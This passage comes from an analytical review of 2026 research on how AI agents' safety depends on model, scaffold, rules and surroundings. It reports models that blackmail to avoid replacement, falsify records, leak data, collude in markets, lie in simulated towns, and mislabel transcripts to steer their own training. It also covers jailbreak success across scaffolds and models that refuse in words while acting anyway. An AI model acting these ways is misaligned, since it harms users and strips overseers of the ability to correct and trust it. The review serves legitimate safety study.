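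| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

With about 500 items per cell, changes of 17 and 19 points are far too large to be due to chance. The scaffold also nearly erased the largest difference between models in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 led Llama 4 by 38 points when asked directly but by 2.4 points in map-reduce, so someone who tested the two only in map-reduce would conclude that they were about equally sycophantic.

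One possible reason is that models differ in how much of the user's self-description they copy into the sub-questions. Claude Opus 4.6 included the user's politics, values or opinions in the sub-questions for 50 percent of the items, and Llama 4 did so for 26 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided siding with the user 19 percent of the time when it included these details and 46 percent when it left them out, which is close to its direct score. This pattern doesn't establish the cause, because Gringras looked for it only after seeing the results and the items in the two groups differ.

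### What a reliability of 0.251 means

A single safety score may be misleading if the models' relative safety changes between tests. A generalizability coefficient of 0.251 means that if Gringras repeated the study with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind, the models' average scores in the two studies would have an expected correlation of about 0.25.

The estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 0.879. At 0, a model's average score would give no information about whether it is safer than the others elsewhere. At 0.879, the ranking would be dependable enough for many purposes. The interval is so wide because the estimate depends heavily on which models the resampling draws. A sample that includes Claude Opus 4.6 twice and omits Llama 4 can produce a very different estimate.

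The estimate also depends on details of the analysis. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy items and to 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini's incomplete results. Before Gringras excluded the faulty records, it was 0. The intervals for all these estimates start at 0 and reach at least 0.75. The study therefore gives no good reason to approve a model based on its average safety score, but it also doesn't show that such averages are useless.

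### The same instructions given to three models

In the sycophancy results, a scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less. Vishwarupe and colleagues looked for a similar difference in how much models help users check the models' answers. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out important information. Two raters, who didn't know which prompt produced each transcript, scored each one 0 for no help with checking, 1 for partial help or 2 for substantial help, such as stating uncertain assumptions. The table shows the average scores on the twelve incomplete questions.

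| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing information first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7 to the top score on all twelve questions but did not change GPT-4o's average. Llama 4 Scout scored highest with the plain prompt, though the differences in its scores could be due to chance.

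The result for Claude is clear, but GPT-4o's is odd because the prompt asked for exactly what the raters were looking for. The paper also prints an example, from outside the blinded test, in which GPT-4o follows this prompt and scores a 2. GPT-4o's response to the prompt may depend on the question, or the instructions may not have reached the model properly during the test. The contrast between the two models needs to be tested again, with a check that the instructions reach GPT-4o properly.

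The four "scaffolds" also consist only of instructions, so the test shows that models can respond differently to the same rules, but not what happens when the tools or memory change.

### From questionnaire answers to an agent's actions

All the evidence so far concerns what models write in reply to questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to what an agent will do. Many safety tests briefly describe a situation and ask a model to judge an action or choose one. Using the results to predict an agent's behavior requires assuming that the model's answers carry over to how it behaves inside the relevant scaffolds, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call "scaffold-generalization".

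They illustrate the problem with a model that is about to be replaced. The questionnaire prompt says that the replacement will happen tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent in that situation would receive a fire safety policy, a list of files, chat messages about lunch and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and nobody would point out the opportunity or ask a yes-or-no question.

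The two cases differ in four ways:

- The agent's input is longer and messier, and it may have to infer the important facts.
- It can combine many small actions instead of choosing from a few prepared answers.
- It receives feedback and can adjust over many steps.
- Its scaffold may add memory and prompts for planning, which change how the model works through the problem.

The argument shows that nobody should assume the transfer holds, but not that it usually fails. Some of the paper's evidence concerns ability, such as an experiment in which access to tools raised a model's accuracy on questions about dates to 27.3 percent, while models without tools scored no more than 3.9 percent. A more capable agent is not necessarily more inclined to cause harm. A questionnaire could also rank models correctly even if it underestimated how often they all misbehave. More relevant evidence comes from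 Andriushchenko and others, who found that models often carried out harmful requests in an agent scaffold after refusing them in chat.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest testing a safety assessment by training models to have a known dangerous tendency, then checking whether the assessment detects it in a range of scaffolds and situations. Psychologists similarly compare scores on an extraversion questionnaire with how outgoing people actually are.

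The same argument applies to training. Standard safety training rewards the better of two written responses to a short prompt, a task that resembles a questionnaire more than an agent's work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and others in which this kind of training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Training the model inside a scaffold should help, but other companies may later run it in scaffolds with different tools, memory and prompts.

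There is little direct evidence on how well safety training carries over from one scaffold to another. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compared how often two differently trained versions of a coding model searched, edited and tested in four scaffolds. The smallest difference between scaffolds was at least 59 times the largest difference between the two versions in the same scaffold. These working habits therefore depended far more on the scaffold than on that difference in training, but the comparison doesn't show whether a reluctance to cause harm depends on the scaffold as much.

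### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Several studies from 2026 measure actions directly. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena, 2026) found that all six models tested sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call in the same response. Even with system prompts that stressed safety, this happened 219 times. A test that scored only the text would have counted those responses as safe.

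*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts. Models made unsafe tool calls for up to 66 percent of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal activity that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring this activity prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. The weaker activity therefore explains only part of the difference between chat and tool use.

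These two studies show that a model's words and actions can differ, but comparing scaffolds requires running the same model in several of them. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) did this with scaffolds built for scientific work. It used PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the first one complies. The attack succeeded on 2 percent of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38 to 60 percent when it ran in a scientific scaffold. GPT-6-Luna's rate rose less, from 2 percent to between 8 and 30 percent. Without the attack, all four models tested complied with harmful requests as often in one of the scaffolds, STELLA, as they did alone, or slightly less often.

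Scaffolds can also change which model looks safest. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could change the rate of successful attacks on the same model more than fourfold. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in the Nanobot scaffold, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes.

*ActBench* (2026) found a larger role for the model. In one scaffold, attack success rates differed by 69.4 points between two models whose runs were equally long. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attacks succeeded at least 73.7 percent of the time in every scaffold tested, so the rates differed by at most 26.3 points across scaffolds. But a rate this high leaves little room for a scaffold to raise it, and the comparison might have come out differently with a safer model.

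*V³AST-Bench* (2026) supports this explanation. Its two weaker models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B, often caused harm whatever the scaffold, while stronger models caused harm in some scaffolds and not in others on the same tasks. But two of the stronger models, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol, differed by 39.3 points in their rates of harmful outcomes in the same scaffold, Codex, although both passed 97.2 percent of the tests of task competence. Both the model and the scaffold can therefore greatly affect harmful actions, even among agents that are equally good at their tasks.

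The scaffold may also determine what an agent can do about a danger the model has recognized. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gave agents risky third-party add-ons. The choice of model mainly affected whether an agent noticed the risk and found a safer way to do the task, but the agent's ability to explicitly stop a risky procedure depended on constraints in the scaffold.

A scaffold can also change how a model fails without changing how often it fails. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which measured task success, not safety, the model GLM acted too early in 66 percent of one set of cases in the ZCode scaffold and never acted in 1 percent. In the Inspect scaffold, it acted too early in 29 percent and never acted in 37 percent. The overall failure rate was nearly the same, but acting too early could be much worse than not acting if the action is a payment or a deletion.

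Ordinary compliance with rules seems to vary less across scaffolds than resistance to attacks does. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) ran four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases about conduct rules in banking. On average, the models handled between 87.3 and 92.1 percent of cases correctly, depending on the scaffold. Of the four, qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant when a reviewer checked its work (93.6 percent) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1 percent), while deepseek-v4.1-flash did about equally well in all five scaffolds. If all four models responded to the scaffolds in the same way, differences this large would still appear about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence that scaffolds affect models differently is suggestive at best.

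## What changes when the rules or the surroundings change and the model does not?

An agent can also behave differently when its model and scaffold stay the same. A user may give it a new goal, a company may add a prohibition, or the folder containing its files may have a different name. Researchers can test these effects by keeping the model fixed and changing one feature of its situation at a time.

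### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, placed 16 models in a simulated company and varied their goals, their instructions and whether they faced replacement. In one version, the agent's goal was to serve American interests. It learned from emails that the company was about to wipe it and that the man in charge of the wipe was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the wipe. The models misbehaved more often when their goals conflicted with the company's or when they faced replacement. Explicitly prohibiting this behavior made it less common but did not eliminate it.

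Those results describe the models of 2025. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option 22 percent of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone in the original test, and Claude Opus 4.5 never does. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

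A perfect score on one test is limited evidence, though. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resemble the test, and the model still misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. It may also recognize that it is being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents being evaluated.

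In the research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training is partly tied to the character called Claude. Under another name, the model may revert to behaving like the AIs in stories from its earlier training data.

### Varying twelve features at once

A common weakness of tests like these is that researchers often have to adjust a scenario until some model misbehaves in it. Suppose they rewrite a scenario that contains a threat until the model blackmails someone, then remove the threat, and the blackmail stops. The threat may have had little to do with the blackmail. The researchers chose the wording because it happened to produce blackmail with the threat in place, so almost any further change would probably make blackmail rarer.

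In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem. They built 11 scenarios in which an agent could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message to the chief executive that recommended discontinuing the agent. They varied 12 features independently and at random, including the agent's goal, threats of replacement, human review of its actions, and the date. When they had to adjust a scenario to get any misbehavior, they tested the changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

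They measured effects as changes in the odds of misbehavior. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 5 percent to about 10 percent, and a rate of 50 percent to 67 percent. Four features had the largest effects:

- a stated goal in the system prompt
- a conflict between the agent's goals and those of the people it works for
- an explicit instruction not to act in ways people would disapprove of
- an instruction to act independently or to consult people first

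When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected a model's behavior in a scenario, it increased misbehavior 92 percent of the time. Threats had less consistent effects. Whether the misbehavior would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't carefully calculating consequences. But the scenarios often discussed threats and conflicts over several paragraphs and were subtler about whether an action would work, so the models may have missed the subtler details.

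The same change could also affect models differently. Adding irrelevant material to a scenario made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less. It made almost no difference to Google's models and had mixed effects on OpenAI's.

A large effect doesn't always mean that a model has bad motives. Goal conflict had an especially strong effect on the Claude 4.5 models in a scenario where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as failing to send it. Pausing to ask may be a reasonable response to a tense situation.

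### The same 13 models in two situations

Lynch and colleagues compared newer models in several simulated workplaces. In one, the founder of a startup that is closing down asks an agent on his laptop to tell investors how much money is left. The files show a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder, and he later asks the agent to "clean up" the record. In another, the agent works for an AI company that may be publishing a misleading safety result. The table shows in how many of 20 runs the agent falsified company records in the first scenario and sent confidential information outside the company in the second.

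| Model | Falsified records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 |

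By a calculation from these counts, differences between models account for 54 percent of the variance among single runs in the fraud scenario and 5 percent in the leak scenario. The 5 percent is about what chance would produce if all 13 models were identical. The same models can therefore look very different in one situation and nearly interchangeable in another.

The counts are not a safety ranking, since Lynch and colleagues developed the fraud scenario largely against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and a version tuned to other models might change the order. Another language model played the people in each scenario and responded to the agent's actions, so the surroundings also varied somewhat between runs. GPT-5.5 altered the records in some runs and refused to help in others. In one run, it warned the investors from the founder's laptop.

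### Changing one sentence

A simpler experiment in the same work controlled the surroundings more tightly. A model read one of 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label it "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant", since Claude had refused. In the standard prompt, one sentence stated that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behavior in future models. In the reversed prompt, that sentence referred to transcripts labeled "compliant" instead.

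Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 attempts with the standard prompt and in 3.3 percent with the reversed one. Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6 to 16.7 percent. Since the transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, what the prompt said the label would be used for must have caused most of the errors. Models from other companies were wrong far less often with the standard prompt, in 1.1 to 14.4 percent of attempts, but all the transcripts showed a Claude model defending values that other Claude models may share.

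Lynch and colleagues then kept the standard prompt and added a stricter definition that counts any refusal, even an ethical one, as non-compliance. The table shows the percentage of attempts with each result.

| Model | Wrong label, original definition | Wrong label, stricter definition | No usable label, stricter definition | Correct label, stricter definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6 | 6.7 | 75.6 | 17.8 |
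| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 92.2 |

The clearer rule eliminated the gap in wrong labels between these two models but opened a 74-point gap in correct labels. Mythos Preview mostly declined to label the transcripts, as its developer permits, while Opus 4.8 mostly followed the definition.

### Details that should not matter

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested details that, unlike a goal or the use of a label, are irrelevant to what an agent should do. They drew on psychological experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful.

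The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They placed each text before moral scenarios that offered a choice between two actions, and measured how the text changed the probability of choosing an action compared with the scenario alone. One action was clearly preferable in 687 scenarios, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 scenarios were real dilemmas.

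In the dilemmas, the texts shifted the probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The shifts were usually smaller in the clear cases, but unpleasant texts lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the better action there by almost 30 points. Images generally had weaker effects.

Much of Llama's drop was not due to the texts being unpleasant. Across the models, unpleasant texts lowered the probability of the better action by at most 9 points more than neutral texts did, so neutral texts must have lowered Llama's probability by about 20 points. Llama seems to have been sensitive to any extra text, which is a less humanlike weakness than sensitivity to unpleasant text.

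The study tested GPT-4.1 and three small open-weight models and measured their answers to short questions, not the actions of agents. A shift in probability also doesn't always change the answer. If a model's probability of helping the victim falls from 95 to 75 percent, helping is still its most likely choice.

The name of a folder may similarly influence coding agents. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) reports that agents skipped authentication (the check on who is using a program) and simplified error handling when the path to their working folder contained words such as "test", "demo" or "poc" (short for proof of concept). In another evaluation, of which cloud provider agents prefer, the user account was named "azureuser". The agents chose Microsoft's Azure, and the testers couldn't tell whether they would have chosen it without that name.

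The operating system also affected which programming tools models chose. When Microsoft gave four models the same prompts on Windows and Linux, several used Microsoft's .NET software on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. A specific request, such as one for a production-ready program with full authentication, usually overrides hints like this from the surroundings.

These reports are plausible, but Microsoft gives no rates or numbers of runs, so the size of the effects is unknown. The effects also depend on the scaffold, which puts the folder path and operating system into the prompt. If the scaffold left out the path, the agent would see the word "test" only if it appeared somewhere else, such as in an error message.

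### A written ban, a fine and a locked door

A written rule is also only text in the prompt, so it works only if the model acts on it. A model may recognize that an action is harmful and still take it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 frequently carried out simulated attacks that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people. Software can enforce a rule by blocking the forbidden action, as Codex's sandbox does, or by penalizing it afterward.

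*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a written ban on collusion to penalties for collusion in a simulated market. Two agents run competing firms that each make two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as the firms' total output of it rises. The firms can collude without communicating if each specializes in a different product.

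The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules. In the first, the agents were told only to maximize profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. In the third, a program checked for signs of collusion and responded with warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profits, and finally suspension from the market. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs with only the profit goal, 44.4 percent with the written ban and 5.6 percent with penalties. The table shows average collusion on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

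| Models running the two firms | No rule | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

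Penalties reduced collusion in all six rows. Under the written ban, the Grok firms colluded less and the GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more, though each average comes from only 15 runs.

Penalties can deter an agent that has no objection to collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns a firm an extra $300 and the chance of a penalty is 50 percent, the penalty has to cost at least $600 to offset the gain.

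The firms still had a choice, and many continued to show signs of collusion. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Only a few rules in the market were impossible to break. For example, a suspended firm produced nothing, whatever quantity its model proposed.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the penalties alone. Firms in the third condition also received a notice every round about what the program was monitoring and how to return to good standing, while the written ban never changed. The program also looked for two of the signs the researchers used to score collusion, specialization and market concentration, so the firms may have learned to avoid those signs in particular. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would help separate the effects.

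Blocking an action works whatever the model is inclined to do, but it stops only that action. In one run of the leak scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors after the company's leadership had dismissed its concern. The software blocked the email, and the agent lacked permission to post in a channel shared with other companies. The agent then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and drafted a question for her, which she posted in the channel.

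### When do models differ most?

Mischel's idea of situational strength suggests that models should differ most when it is unclear what they ought to do. The market experiment supports this only in part. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six rows is 0.54 points under penalties, 0.80 with no rule, and 1.20 under the written ban. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, six identical pairs of firms would differ as much as the rows under the written ban in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments. The differences in the other two conditions could easily be due to chance.

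Even without a rule, the market was not a weak situation, because every firm was instructed to maximize profit and dividing the market served that goal. The written ban conflicted with this incentive, so the result depended more on how each model handled the conflict. Penalties largely removed the conflict by making collusion expensive. The labeling experiment also created a conflict, because an accurate answer could lead to a consequence that some models apparently tried to avoid. In the fraud scenario, a user's request conflicted with evidence of wrongdoing. Models may therefore differ most when two demands conflict and nothing outside the model settles which one prevails. This interpretation was made after the fact, since none of these experiments was designed to vary the strength of a conflict.

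A situation that seems clear to researchers may also be unclear to a model. The payment in the fraud scenario looks suspicious to someone who reads all the files together, but the agent found the evidence gradually, and the founder had an innocent explanation for it. Mischel's definition of a strong situation also requires that people have the skill to respond appropriately, and a small model may lack the skill to ignore irrelevant text, such as a paragraph about a foul smell. In the distractor study, Llama-3.2-3B was the only model that such text affected more in clear cases than in dilemmas.

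## What happens when different models live under the same rules?

An agent's surroundings can also include other agents, whose actions depend on their own models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days and compared what happened with different models. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

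### Five towns with the same start

Every town began with the same ten characters. Kade, for example, was a risk researcher who took gambles that others avoided. Anchor was a "conflict mediator" with instructions to "manufacture productive conflict". The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for moving, talking, writing and voting. Some let them punch or threaten each other, steal, and set fire to buildings.

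An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on grants. Agents can also propose new laws, which pass with 70 percent approval.

The prompt and the tool descriptions stated that violence, theft and arson were crimes, but the prompt also listed punching and intimidating among the ways to restore "influence", one of the agents' needs. The rules were written down but not enforced. Agents could complain to the police, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that no complaint had any effect.

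| Town | Agents alive at the end | Violations per 100 actions | Voting | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favor | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favor | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6 | Few proposals, high approval | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | About 1.4 | Most votes, close to 55% in favor | 12 |

The rate for the mixed town is calculated from the paper's figures for individual agents, which add up to 237 violations. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a page on the website of Emergence AI, the company behind the study, gives 352 crimes for the same town, 683 for Gemini, 183 for Grok and 2 for GPT-5-mini. Fortune (2026) repeated the Grok figure. Neither the paper nor the company's page explains the gap. The paper also attributes 28 fires to one agent, Flora, in one passage and 56 in another.

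### The town with no crimes and the most verified lies

The Claude town looks best on crime and worst on honesty. In almost all of its verified deceptions, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the town's ledger showed that it still had credits.

To find such cases, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flag possible deceptions among 70,489 logged actions. They then checked the flags against records of credits, votes and other actions, which removed many errors. For instance, Gemini had flagged an agent's accusation of theft and arson as fabricated when it was true. They also set aside 11 flags in the Claude town that came from two declared experiments, in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react.

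The Claude town's lead in deception is less clear than it looks from the counts. A lie told to five agents counts as five deceptions, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that the town's 29 flags, including the experiments, came from about six episodes. The Claude town also had more time to accumulate deceptions. It averaged 1.2 per day over 15 days, while the Grok town averaged about 1 per day before its last agent died on the fourth day.

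The audit could confirm only lies that contradicted a record. It left eight flags unresolved in the Gemini town and nine in the mixed town. If all of them were lies, the Gemini town would have 13 deceptions, still fewer than the Claude town, but the mixed town would have 21.

A town's survival doesn't show that it was peaceful either. No agents died in the Gemini town, which had the highest rate of violations. The GPT-5-mini town had hardly any crime, but all its agents died because they neglected to keep themselves alive. The Grok agents may have died for the same reason. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs and concluded that agents appeared to have died from lack of energy, not from crime, some of them with unspent credits.

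### The same models with different neighbors

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The table compares each model's violations per 100 actions in the mixed town and in its own town.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

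Akkil and colleagues attribute these changes to "normative drift", in which an agent's conduct shifts toward that of the agents around it. They conclude that safety depends on the whole population as well as the model.

The increase for Claude consists of three acts by one agent, Kade. Flora, a Gemini agent, had spent days setting fire to buildings, including Kade's home and the public library twice each. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade had committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At its mixed-town rate of three violations in 4,122 actions, we would expect about 1.3 in 1,826 actions, so finding none would not be surprising even if Kade was equally likely to commit violations in both towns.

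More importantly, nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so we can't tell from that run how its residents would respond to arson. Kade may have picked up a bad norm from its neighbors, or it may have had a stable tendency to retaliate that nothing in the Claude town triggered. One episode isn't enough to tell whether Kade consistently retaliates when provoked this way, but a second run with the same provocation would help.

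The drop for Grok is much larger. The three Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, whereas at the rate in their own town they would have committed about 105. Their neighbors' example may have restrained them, as Akkil and colleagues suggest, but two other explanations don't require any change in how a Grok agent responds to a given situation.

One possible explanation is that each offense can provoke more. The Grok town's first recorded fight began when Blackbox punched Anchor, which punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora back. Suppose that agents on each of two models commit 10 unprovoked offenses, and that each offense leads to an average of 0.5 more with the first model and 0.9 more with the second. The totals are 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 and 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. If the second model's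 agents lived among neighbors that never hit back, their total could fall from 100 to about 10, even if they remained just as ready to retaliate. However, the mixed town had many offenses that could have provoked retaliation, so this explanation works only if few of them targeted the Grok agents.

The other explanation is that the Grok agents had different roles. In the mixed town, Gemini ran Anchor and Flora, while Grok ran Blackbox, Genome and Anvil. If Anchor and Flora had produced most of the violence in the Grok town, Grok's rate would have dropped simply because Gemini now had those roles. Roles had a similar effect when Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with a newer Grok model. In five runs without enforcement, Anchor committed 152 of 191 crimes, so the average was 19 crimes per agent with Anchor and 4 without it. Violence seems to have been more widespread in the original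 Grok town, where five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day, so the change of roles probably explains only part of the drop.

### Model or role?

Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model rather than the role, because Kade's violation rate was 0.07 percent on Claude and 3.6 percent on Grok. But the first figure comes from the mixed town and the second from the Grok town, so Kade's neighbors changed along with its model. A fair comparison would require results for Kade running on Grok in the mixed town, which the study didn't include.

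Agents that share a model can also differ greatly. Flora and Mira, both on Gemini, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. Anchor, the third Gemini agent, committed three. Anchor took only about 500 actions, but at Mira's rate it would still have committed about 16 violations, and at Flora's about 39.

| Agent in the mixed town | Model | Punches and threats | Thefts | Arsons | Violations per 100 actions |
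|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Gemini | 77 | 9 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Mira | Gemini | 66 | 11 | 25 | 3.1 |
| Anchor | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Blackbox | Grok | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Anvil | Grok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Genome | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Spark | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Kade | Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Lovely | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

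The paper labels the first column of counts only "Viol.", but the column appears to cover threats as well as punches, since Kade's single entry there was a threat.

Differences between models account for about 45 percent of the variance among these ten rates. With only ten agents and four models, the model's share would average 33 percent even if we shuffled the rates among the agents at random. The two agents with the highest rates would share a model in 8 of 45 cases, or about 18 percent of the time, by chance. The mixed town alone is therefore weak evidence that the model determines how often an agent breaks the rules. The high rate in the Gemini-only town makes it more likely that Gemini 3 Flash was at least part of the cause.

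The table can't separate the model's effect from the role's, because each role ran on only one model. Lovely, whose description calls it the city's "memory and conscience", ran on Claude. Flora, whose description suggests using resources to "destabilize rivals", ran on Gemini.

### How much can one run show?

The ten agents in a town react to one another, so they are not ten independent tests. One early feud can raise the rate for everyone. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the general pattern stayed the same, but their figures come from one representative run per town. They make no statistical claims about which model is better.

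Crime counts varied widely between runs of the rebuilt town. The original software isn't public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues worked from the published prompts, role descriptions and logs. Their version had 39 tools and ran for two or three simulated days. The first three runs without enforcement had 33, 4 and 0 crimes. Five later runs, all under the same rules, had between 2 and 123. If the original towns varied even a fraction as much, the gap between Gemini's 5.3 percent and Grok's 4.6 percent means very little.

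The rebuilt town doesn't independently confirm that Grok is violent, though. Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted its rules, for example by making crime more rewarding, until the Grok agents behaved much as they had in the original. They also tested no other model, so their runs can't show whether the same changes would have made Claude agents violent.

Early deaths complicate the comparison further. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then leveled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior may have reached saturation or that the agents may have developed some restraint. But Emergence AI reports that crime leveled off when seven of the ten agents died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes or suffer them. Dividing violations by actions corrects for the smaller number of actions, but not for survivors having fewer agents to come into conflict with.

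The choice of models also limits the results. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and stronger models from the same companies might behave differently. The comparison may have been uneven, since Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, not its smallest. Each agent's prompt named its model, so changing the model also changed a line of the prompt.

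The towns' rules also soon diverged. The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution, the mixed town added 15, and the Gemini town added 12, while the other two added none. Within a day, the Claude town had a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. These laws may have affected later behavior, but the agents living under them had also written them. Because every town started with the same rules, the study provides no way to estimate how much difference the rules made.

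### Rotating models among personas

Running a mixed society for longer would not solve these problems. In the AI Village, which has grown to 27 agents, agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as running online stores. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes it as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment.

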